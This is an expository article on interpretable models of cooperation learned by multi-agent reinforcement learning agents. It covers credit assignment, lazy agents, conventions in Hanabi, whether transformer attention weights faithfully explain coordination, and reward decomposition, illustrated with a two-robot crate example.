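# Interpretable models of cooperation learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

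## What do agents learn when they learn to cooperate?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to act in a shared environment through trial, error and reward. Researchers have used it for robots, video games and, more recently, groups of language models that work on a problem together. Agents trained this way often learn to cooperate by splitting up the work, waiting for one another and keeping out of one another's way. But this skill is stored in the weights of neural networks, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. An interpretable model of cooperation describes the skill in a form a person can follow, such as a short set of rules or a breakdown of how much of a reward each agent earned.

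### Agents, policies and values

An agent is a program or machine that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and then picks an action. What it takes in at one moment is its observation, and the rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's goal, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is to maximise its cumulative reward, or return. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

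return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given situation and follows its policy from then on. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, estimates these numbers from experience. After every step it moves the old estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

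Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, a′ an action available there, and α the size of the adjustment. An agent with good Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value. Other methods adjust the policy directly. Many of these also train a second network, the critic, and use its value estimates to decide which actions to make more likely.

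The usual formal model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists its parts: a set of agents, a set of states, actions and observations for each agent, probabilities for how joint actions change the state and what each agent then observes, and one reward function for the whole team. At each step, all agents act at once, each using only its own observations, and none sees the full state. The same observation can therefore require different actions at different times, so a good policy usually depends on the agent's whole history. Amato notes that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse.

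A policy written out in full is a table with one row for each possible history, so it quickly becomes too long for a person to read. An agent with two possible observations per step needs about 32 rows for a task of five steps and over a quadrillion for a task of fifty. Neural networks make such tasks manageable by compressing the table, but people cannot inspect the compressed form row by row.

### Shared rewards and social dilemmas

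In a common-reward task, all agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide and the difficulty is coordination. In a mixed-motive task, each agent has its own reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with football. Players who care only about winning face a common-reward task. If players are paid for each goal they score, a player may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger bribe to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's interest directly opposes the team's.

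That last case is a social dilemma: each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* retells with two suspects. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying whatever the other does, but when both testify, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

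In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single choice. DeepMind's researchers studied sequential social dilemmas, where agents must learn a long series of moves to cooperate or defect. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The agents coexisted peacefully when apples were plentiful and fired more often as apples became scarce.

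The two types of task also differ in what counts as success. A common-reward team has one score. In a social dilemma, researchers can measure the total reward, the reward of the worst-off agent or inequality, as Du and colleagues point out, and a group that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

Much of the research relies on a handful of test tasks:

- SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, gives each agent one unit to command in a small battle from the video game StarCraft II, with a common reward; SMACv2 adds random starting positions and unit types.
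- Overcooked puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, cook and serve, and share the reward for each dish.
- Clean Up is a social dilemma in which agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing.
- Pursuit games send several hunters after prey that a single hunter cannot easily catch.

### Two robots and a crate

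Even a much smaller task shows why cooperation is hard to explain. Two robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy crate. Each chooses "lift" or "stay" without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 10 if both lift and 0 otherwise.

| | Robot B lifts | Robot B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot A stays** | 0 | 0 |

The Q-value of lifting for robot A depends partly on how often robot B lifts. If robot B lifts with probability p, the Q-value of "lift" for robot A is 10p, and the Q-value of "stay" is 0. The Q-value of "lift" is therefore 10 with a partner that always lifts, 5 with one that lifts half the time, and 0 with one that never lifts, even though robot A's body, position and action are identical in all three cases. Robot B's Q-value for lifting depends on robot A's behavior in the same way.

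Asking how much each robot contributed does not help much either. Take away robot A's lift and the whole 10 disappears. Take away robot B's and the whole 10 disappears again. Each robot can lay claim to everything, and the claims add up to 20 for a reward of 10. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to settle such claims.)

It is stable for both robots to lift, since neither can improve on that outcome. It is also stable for both to stay, since a robot that starts to lift alone still earns 0. The best joint policy is obvious from the table, but each robot has only its own actions and the rewards of 10 or 0 it receives.

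### Training together, acting alone

Suppose that during training robot A lifts while robot B, which is exploring, stays. Both receive 0, and the reward doesn't show whose choice was at fault. Working out which agent and which action earned a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "spurious rewards" for reward signals that reach one agent but originate in a teammate's behaviour, which that agent may not observe. It also cites an older finding that independent Q-learning agents cannot tell a teammate's exploration from chance, and fail at a problem with just two agents and three actions each.

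A related problem is that robot B's behavior changes during training. This changes p, and therefore the value of lifting for robot A, even though the crate stays the same. Each agent's learning alters the environment in which the others learn, which Du and colleagues call non-stationarity.

The common remedy is to use more information in training than the agents will have afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where a central critic can receive the full state and every agent's action, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations. In the crate task, a central critic would learn the four entries of the table, which don't change with how often either robot lifts. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each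 robot acts alone.

Amato knows of no formal definition of this approach, and he includes in it any method that uses information during training that the agents lack later. A central critic is not always an improvement. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared centralized and decentralized critics in theory and across a wide set of environments, and found advantages and drawbacks in both.

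An explanation built from the central critic describes the signal that shaped the agents during training, but not what a robot computes when it lifts. During execution, the robot no longer has the critic, and it never had the critic's information.

### The lazy agent

Poor credit assignment can leave a team with a member that does almost nothing, which Sunehag and colleagues named the lazy agent problem. They trained pairs of agents in small grid mazes, and when a single central learner controlled both, one agent ended up active and the other idle. This happens when one agent learns something useful first. The other agent's random attempts then get in the way and lower the team's reward, so training pushes that agent towards inactivity. They give the example of a two-player football team that shares a reward for goals. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that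 player learns not to shoot.

A lazy agent in a common-reward task receives the same reward as its teammate, and it relies on the teammate's work only because training gave it no incentive to do anything else. The word "lazy" is misleading because it suggests a free-rider, which in a social dilemma gains more than the others by leaving them to contribute.

In the crate task, neither robot can be lazy, because the crate moves only if both lift. If the crate were light enough for one robot to lift, robot B could stand by forever while the team still scored 10 every time. We couldn't detect this from the score, which is one of the more practical reasons to want a readable account of which robot does what.

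As one remedy, Sunehag and colleagues tested giving both agents the same network weights. This helped in Fetch, a game in which two agents carry objects back to a base, when the map made them share a single corridor. On that map, agents with separate weights developed the lazy pattern, while agents with shared weights and a label for their role learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights caused difficulties in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

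The problem has since returned in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among five recurring failures of such teams. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a system in which an agent that plans and monitors takes turns with an agent that carries out the reasoning. To measure influence, they blocked the model's attention to everything one agent had written in a given turn and recorded how much the prediction of the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often merely summarised or copied the planner. Although most of the teamwork had gone, the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell only from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of about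 three problems.

These two agents were the same network with different instructions, so sharing weights did not prevent laziness. Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training objective, a different cause from the one in the football case. The objective divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. This favoured short conversations, and conversations tend to be short when one side contributes little. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

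### Conventions

Suppose now that there are two crates, one on the left and one on the right, and the team earns 10 if both robots go to the same one. A pair that trains together will settle on one crate, and which one depends on chance events early in training. A choice like this among equally good ways of coordinating is called a convention. Two robots from different training runs will choose the same crate only half the time, so they will earn an average of 5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with higher stakes, in which robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right will crash half the time with partners from another run.

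*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot confer each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine because it is worth more. Agents that have not trained together and pick at random among those nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points, so they should choose the only lever worth 0.9.

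They then measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. Out of a maximum score of 25, one type of agent averaged 23.97 with the partner it had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took that hint to mean "play your second card".

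The collapse is not universal. The twelve agents in that comparison differed in both network design and random starting point. A different agent, which Hu and colleagues had picked because it did well with unfamiliar partners, still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in starting point. Other-play, the method they propose, shuffles the colour names separately for each player during training, so that conventions based on particular colours no longer help. It raised the score from 2.52 to 15.32. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that methods of this type remove arbitrary conventions but do not settle what the agents should coordinate on instead when several candidates look alike.

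An explanation of one trained team may not hold for another. In Hanabi, for example, a hint about the fifth colour can mean "discard" to one pair of agents but not to another. A researcher who wants to learn about Hanabi itself, or about cooperation in general, therefore has to compare many training runs.

### Two meanings of "model of cooperation"

In this literature, a "model of cooperation" can mean a readable account of what artificial agents have learned, which is good if it matches those agents. The phrase can also mean the trained agents themselves, used as a model of people, and then the standard is how well they match people.

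DeepMind used trained agents to study social dilemmas, varying the agents' capacity to carry out complex strategies. In Gathering, a game about collecting apples, agents with more capacity fired at each other more often, however scarce the apples were. In Wolfpack, a hunting game that rewards close coordination, agents with more capacity cooperated more. DeepMind presents the trained agents as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the rational actor of economic theory. The agents therefore model an idealised person, and only experiments that put people in the same tasks can show how closely real people resemble them.

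*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) argues that MARL has an advantage over older mathematical models of cooperation. Those models tend to offer "cooperate" as a ready-made action, whereas MARL agents have to discover what cooperating consists of, in environments that resemble real ones more closely. The older models are easier to interpret, however. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, is simple to state, and researchers can often derive the conditions under which such strategies spread. The paper warns that MARL simulations take a lot of computation, are highly random and have many free parameters, which makes their results hard to interpret. A simulation in which cooperation appears for reasons nobody can identify explains little about why people cooperate, so its scientific use also depends on a readable account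 of what the agents learned. Even an exact account may not explain human cooperation, because what it describes, such as a private code between two Hanabi agents, may have no counterpart among human players.

### What makes an explanation faithful

A policy is interpretable by design if people can read it directly, for instance as a short list of rules. A policy network that wasn't built to be readable can instead be explained post hoc, after training. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favour post hoc methods for multi-agent systems, saying that readable designs often perform worse and work poorly with many agents. They concede that post hoc methods can produce illusory explanations, and that no set of correct explanations exists to check them against.

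On either route, an explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that also applies outside language processing. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it describes what actually determines the system's behaviour. Suppose robot B carries a lamp that happened to be lit whenever the robot stood ready at the crate during training. The explanation "Robot A lifts because its partner is ready" sounds right and fits every recorded lift. But if robot A also lifts when someone takes robot B away and leaves the lit lamp at the crate, the explanation is unfaithful. Robot A is responding to the lamp, so the team will fail when the bulb burns out.

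Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems good cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the system worked would not need the explanation. Improvement in users' performance does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false.

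The remaining tests are indirect. Researchers can erase the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes, as with the lamp. If the explanation is itself a working model, such as a decision tree, they can count how often it chooses the same action as the original network. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the system will be faithful in every case, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

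They apply the same standard to systems designed to be interpretable, whose readability they treat as unproven until someone tests it. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights its inputs. Many researchers assumed attention could be read directly until experiments cast doubt on this.

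## Can a transformer's attention show how agents coordinate?

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, the mechanism that Jacovi and Goldberg used as their cautionary example. An agent whose policy is a transformer gives a weight to each teammate and object it observes before it picks an action. Researchers can draw these weights as a heatmap, which appears to show what the agent took into account, but they have argued since 2019 over whether such heatmaps are faithful.

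### From scores to weights

Suppose robot A is at the crate and observes robot B, the crate and the lamp. The network represents each of them, and robot A itself, as a list of numbers. From robot A's list it computes a query. From each observed item's list it computes a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information the item passes on. Training adjusts the matrices that produce all three. The calculation then has three steps:

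score(j) = q · k(j) / √d

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(n))]

output = weight(1) v(1) + … + weight(n) v(n)

Here q is the query, k(j) and v(j) are the key and value of item j, and d is the number of entries in the query. The dot product q · k(j) multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The middle step, called softmax, makes all the weights positive and has them add up to 1.

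In this example, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for robot B, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the crate and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the lamp. Since d is 4, the network divides each dot product by 2. Each value is a single number to keep the example short.

| Input | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot B | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
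| Crate | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

A heatmap of these weights would show robot A attending mostly to its partner, but the lamp supplies 0.45 of the total output of 0.83, more than half, because its value is so large. *CoFlow* (2026), which presents a method for learning teamwork from recorded data, gives a similar warning about its own attention maps, since one agent's effect on another also depends on the size of the matrices involved.

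Real transformers run several such calculations, called heads, in parallel and stack them in layers. After one layer, the list for robot B contains some information about the crate and the lamp, so a weight on "robot B" in the next layer is partly a weight on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard corrections. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers to track this mixing. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs, and accounts for the rest of the network as well as attention.

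### Heatmaps from a collecting game

Motokawa and Sugawara began in 2021 with MAT-DQN, which adds a transformer to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. MAT-DQN agents trained individually on a cooperative patrolling task did better than agents with an ordinary deep Q-network, and heatmaps from the attention heads indicated which inputs influenced the MAT-DQN agents. In *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Motokawa and Sugawara used attention weights to study when agents make way for one another.

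The 2023 version, DA6-X, was meant to show how an agent's circumstances change what it attends to. Eight agents collect objects on a 25 by 25 grid, and each sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it. An agent's reward is +1 for each object of its assigned type that it collects in its assigned region and −1 for a collision. The network condenses the agent's position on the map into a list of numbers, the saliency vector, and then uses this vector to gather information from the local view. Only the saliency vector reaches the part of the network that estimates Q-values, so the vector's attention weights show where in the view that information came from.

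In one test, Motokawa and Sugawara placed an agent between a nearer and a farther object, with a second agent beside the nearer one. In the upper right of the map, where both agents may collect that object, the first agent gave the second an attention weight of 0.128 and left for the farther object. In the lower left, where the second agent earns nothing for collecting it, the weight was 0.106 and the first agent took the nearer object. They conclude that the agent had learned when a teammate is worth coordinating with. An older version that didn't use position produced the same heatmap in both places.

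The agent in this example did change direction, but it is less clear that the attention weight explains why. The weight changed by only 0.022, and nobody altered it to see whether the direction would follow. In another scene, an agent that also knew the positions of all objects gave a competitor a weight of 0.124, almost the same as in the first scene, but moved towards the contested objects alongside the competitor. A similar weight accompanied both yielding and competing, which makes the explanation harder to defend. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of their explanations, and say that this could be fatal in applications such as self-driving systems.

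Small differences like this are common in the literature. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) computes how strongly each unit in a StarCraft team depends on its teammates. During a simple retreat, one unit's dependence was split 0.502 to 0.498. When a teammate later chased an enemy and the unit supported it from a distance, the unit's dependence on that teammate rose to 0.541. The support could explain the rise, but several other explanations might also fit what happened on screen.

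### Agents that choose in turn

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) uses a transformer to choose agents' actions one after another. Its model, the Multi-Agent Transformer, is not a version of MAT-DQN despite the name. At each time step, an encoder processes the whole team's observations. A decoder then picks the agents' actions, adding each one to its input before picking the next. A mask blocks attention to agents that have yet to choose. Once every agent has an action, the team carries them all out together.

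In the crate task, this means robot B doesn't have to guess what robot A will do. If robot A has already chosen "lift", robot B can lift too. But something has to collect both robots' observations and pass on the choices, so the robots no longer act independently.

The method rests on a result about advantages. The advantage of an action is the expected return once an agent has chosen it, minus the expected return just before that choice, given what earlier agents have chosen and averaging over what later agents might do. For a team that chooses in the order 1, 2, …, n, the advantages add up:

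A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A(a₁) + A(a₂ | a₁) + … + A(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The sum works because each term starts from the expected return at which the previous term ended.

Suppose both robots lift or stay at random, with equal probability. Before either has chosen, the expected reward is 10 × ¼ = 2.5. Robot A chooses "lift", which raises the expected reward to 5, so its advantage is 2.5. Robot B then chooses "lift", which raises the reward to 10, so its advantage is 5. The two advantages add up to 7.5, the difference between the 10 earned and the 2.5 expected. If robot A had chosen "stay", its advantage would have been −2.5, and robot B's advantage would have been 0 if it had then chosen "lift".

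These shares add up correctly, unlike the two claims to the whole 10, but they depend on which robot chooses first. If robot B chooses first, it gets 2.5 and robot A gets 5, although each robot does the same thing as before. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives each robot 3.75. STAS, a transformer that divides returns among agents, deals with credit more directly.

The order matters less for training. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the team's total advantage must be positive whatever the order, and the training procedure reshuffles the order. The procedure computes one joint advantage for the whole team rather than estimating the separate terms, so nobody can read the 2.5 and the 5 off a trained Multi-Agent Transformer.

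The decoder's attention weights also need careful interpretation. The agent that chooses first puts no weight on a teammate's action because the mask blocks it, but its choice may still depend heavily on that teammate's observation, which reaches it through the encoder.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the ordering of agents a key modelling choice, and several later methods try to improve it. *PMAT* (2025) scores the agents and derives an order from the scores, while *AOAD-MAT* (2025) trains the network to predict which agent should choose next. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proposes a version that doesn't depend on order. Methods that learn an order select it because it improves the team's results, so it need not be a chain of command in which the agents that choose early matter most.

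### Roles in the query and the key

*Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (Hong, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to read a team's convention from attention. Hong adapted SMACv2 so that each unit has one of three roles: Strike deals damage from a distance, Vanguard fights at the front, and Support assists the others. The network computes the query from a unit's description of itself, and the key and value from its description of each ally. Both descriptions include the role label, so the attention score between two units depends directly on their pair of roles. An ordinary network would receive the labels as part of one long list of inputs and have no separate component for comparing roles.

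Hong compared five versions. In the full version, an extra round of attention first shared information among the allies' descriptions, and the unit then attended to the results. The plain networks had no attention. Hong trained each version five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements. The reward was 80 per cent individual and 20 per cent team average, so the task was not purely common-reward.

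| Version | Role labels | Policies | Win rate, three against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | One per role | 0.794 |
| Attention without the exchange between allies | Yes | One per role | 0.656 |
| Plain network | Yes | One per role | 0.480 |
| Full attention | No | One shared | 0.654 |
| Plain network | No | One per role | 0.464 |

Attention clearly helped in these small battles. Role labels raised the plain network's win rate by only 1.6 percentage points, which is within the noise. The full attention network's win rate was 14 points lower without labels, but the version without labels also used one policy for all units instead of one per role. As Hong points out, the labels therefore contributed at most 14 points.

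The plain network may also do worse partly because it has to process whatever fills empty input slots, which attention masks out. When Hong tried different fillers, the best one raised the plain network's win rate by 10.7 points, about a third of the gap between the plain network and the full attention network.

Hong then repeated the comparison with larger teams, and also tested networks trained on three against three in larger battles without further training.

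| Battle | Attention, trained at this size | Plain, trained at this size | Attention, trained at 3v3 | Plain, trained at 3v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3v3 | 0.794 | 0.480 | 0.796 | 0.468 |
| 6v6 | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.212 | 0.084 |
| 9v9 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.224 | 0.084 |

Attention gives almost no advantage to teams trained at the larger sizes, and Hong does not claim that the differences there are significant. At nine against nine, the attention network trained on small battles won twice as often as the one trained on large battles, partly because training went badly at that size. At six against six, where training went better, the attention network trained on small battles did much worse than the one trained for the task. The plain network also scored slightly higher at nine against nine when trained on small battles, though it rarely won in either case.

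To describe the convention, Hong averaged the weights that each role gave to each other role in the full attention network, with the spread across training runs shown after the ± sign:

| | To Strike | To Vanguard | To Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From Strike** | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| **From Vanguard** | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| **From Support** | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

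Hong measured how concentrated this pattern is by the standard deviation of its entries, which was 0.246. For comparison, Hong built a similar matrix from the plain network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would change the output. Its standard deviation was 0.055. This 4.5-fold difference is the study's main evidence that attention makes roles visible.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 0.246 includes three diagonal entries that are always zero (a unit has no ally slot for itself). If every role divided its attention evenly between its two teammates, the standard deviation would still be 0.236. The six entries that can vary have a standard deviation of only 0.087. The plain network's figure must come from a matrix built differently, because a matrix with a zero diagonal and rows that sum to 1 cannot have a standard deviation below 0.236. A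 second task, in which three agents capture zones on a grid, gave 0.252. Hong takes this as a replication, but it is also close to the value for an even split.

Hong had predicted that Strike would attend mainly to Support. In an earlier analysis of three training runs, Strike favoured Vanguard instead. With five runs, Strike favoured Support in four. Hong attributes the earlier result to the small sample. Four out of five is not much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five. But Hong reports the same count at nine against nine.

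Hong also expected Vanguard's attention to change most when allies spread out. Vanguard's weights changed by at most 0.066 and Support's by 0.074, which Hong treats as a tie, while Strike's changed by 0.024. Hong's other two predictions were that attention is more concentrated than the plain network and that removing labels lowers the win rate. Overall, Hong counts three of the four predictions as confirmed.

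All three preferences in the matrix are smaller than the variation between training runs. Vanguard's average weight on Strike, for example, is 0.065 above an even split, but the standard deviation across runs is 0.203. If different runs learned different conventions, as the Hanabi agents did, the average may not describe any of the trained teams well.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention in networks that classify text or answer questions about it. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

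For the agreement test, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37 in a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. They attribute the difference to the recurrent network mixing the words together before attention weights them, so a weight on one word may concern information from another.

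They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but an alternative set that emphasised "was" produced practically the same prediction. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when the network detected diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence.

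In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that the existence of another set of weights does not make the original set meaningless. Attention may provide one of several possible explanations. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. No trained model had been shown to produce such weights.

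They proposed several tests of their own. One sets all attention weights to the same value and retrains the network. For classifying news articles, this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 out of 1, so the learned weights could explain little of the network's performance. For the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test compares networks trained from different random seeds to measure how much the weights vary when no one tries to manipulate them.

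Wiegreffe and Pinter also managed to train complete networks that made the same predictions with different attention. But these alternative weights were usually less useful for guiding a simpler network. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.700 with the alternative weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They concluded that attention can offer plausible explanations and does capture something about the task, but that anyone who wants the single faithful explanation should be cautious.

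Much of this early evidence comes from recurrent networks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments on transformers in which researchers removed individual heads. Heads with high attention weights were not always the most important. Removing some heads that put high weights on neighbouring words made little difference, while other heads with lower weights were essential for rare words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

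*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention as an explanation, since saliency methods are designed to measure how inputs affect an output. Saliency methods also have problems in reinforcement learning. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected claims that researchers had based on attention and saliency maps of game-playing agents. One claim was that, in the submarine game Seaquest, the agent's attention focuses on the oxygen bar as oxygen runs low, and the submarine then surfaces to refill. The paper treats such maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should test by changing the game.

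Akula and Zhu's (2022) user study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures, and found that attention still did not work as an explanation for increasing people's trust and reliance. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is evidence about how useful attention is to people and does not settle whether it is faithful.

### Hiding a teammate

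Hong cites this dispute and does not claim that attention weights cause behaviour. To check whether the weights are informative, Hong blanked out one ally's description at a time and measured how much the unit's action probabilities changed. Jain and Wallace's test of deleting a word is similar. If the weights are informative, hiding an ally with a high weight should change the policy more than hiding one with a low weight.

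In the full attention network at three against three, the correlation between the two measures was 0.655. It rose to 0.976 after Hong rescaled each role's effects to add up to 1, as attention weights do. This rescaling removes information about how much a role depends on its teammates overall. Softmax has the same limitation, because a unit that almost ignores both teammates still has to divide a total weight of 1 between them. The weights may therefore show which teammate matters more to a unit without showing whether either matters much.

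Even the correlation of 0.976 is hard to assess. Each role has two possible teammates, so the matrix contains only three independent comparisons. Hong does not state whether the correlation included the zeros on the diagonal. With the zeros included, two unrelated patterns with this much variation would correlate at about 0.92, and a pattern with every preference reversed would still reach 0.83. If the zeros were excluded, 0.976 is much better evidence, though still from three comparisons.

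The exchange of information between allies makes the attention weights harder to interpret, a problem related to the one Jain and Wallace raise. By the time a Strike unit attends to Support, the description of Support may already include information about Vanguard. The weights should be easier to attribute in the version without this exchange, where Strike favoured Vanguard in four of five runs, with average weights of 0.751 for Vanguard and 0.249 for Support. The preference for Support in the version with the exchange may therefore reflect how the network routes information more than what the task requires.

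Hong also hid allies from the network without attention in nine-against-nine battles. Its action probabilities changed far more than the attention network's, and the most influential ally slot differed between runs. But this network won only 6 per cent of its battles, so its erratic responses may be due more to failed training than to the lack of attention.

Hong did not run Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights, which would fit this case well because Strike's average attention weights are already close to 0.5 each. Training the full network with the attention weights fixed at 0.5 would show whether the learned preferences contribute anything to the win rate of 0.794.

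*CoFlow* comes closer to intervening on attention itself by gradually turning down the attention between agents in a game where a team has to cover several landmarks. The agents covered more landmarks with attention at full strength and crowded onto the same one when it was turned down, so the exchange of information mattered. But the attention weights were nearly uniform, so a heatmap would not have shown how the agents divided the landmarks among themselves. In a StarCraft battle, the same architecture produced weights grouped by unit type, which looks more informative but doesn't establish that the grouping helped.

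Judging a network by how clear its attention pattern is can therefore be misleading. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) presents its StarCraft transformer's less diffuse average attention as an advantage over a rival. But a diffuse map may be accurate if the agent uses many inputs, and averaging over whole episodes can blur weights that were sharp at each moment.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) applies attention to agent-action pairs, in games defined by tables like the one for the crate. In one game, the average attention map linked each agent's choice of a given action to the others' choice of the same action. For the crate, such a map could connect "robot A lifts" with "robot B lifts", which describes coordination more closely than a weight on robot B as a whole. The evidence is still only that the map matches the known solution, and a network could reach the same solution with a different map.

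In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as part of its observation, and an additional training objective steers its own attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next. An agent's map can therefore influence what its partner does. This doesn't show that the map explains the agent's own action, and training attention to land on sensible objects makes the map look plausible whether or not it does.

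## How can a shared reward be divided to explain cooperation?

A reward counts something in the task, such as parcels delivered or prey caught, so it is easier to interpret than an attention weight, which has no meaning outside the network that computed it. Reward decomposition splits the reward into smaller amounts, each assigned to a type of event, an agent or a moment in time. The amounts should add up to the original reward, but many different splits do, so a correct sum does not show that a split is right.

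### Dividing by type

Many rewards are already sums. A delivery robot may gain points for parcels and lose points for collisions, but an ordinary learning algorithm receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent the separate amounts during training. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c:

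R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total Q-value, but the total is now broken down into parts. Suppose a robot with a parcel reaches a narrow doorway as a second robot approaches from the other side. The first robot can wait or go.

| | Delivery | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Go** | 7 | −4 | 3 |
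| **Wait minus go** | −2 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. Waiting gives up 2 points of delivery and saves 3.5 points of collisions, so the robot waits to avoid a collision. The breakdown for "wait" alone would be misleading because its largest entry is the 5 for delivery, even though delivery favors going.

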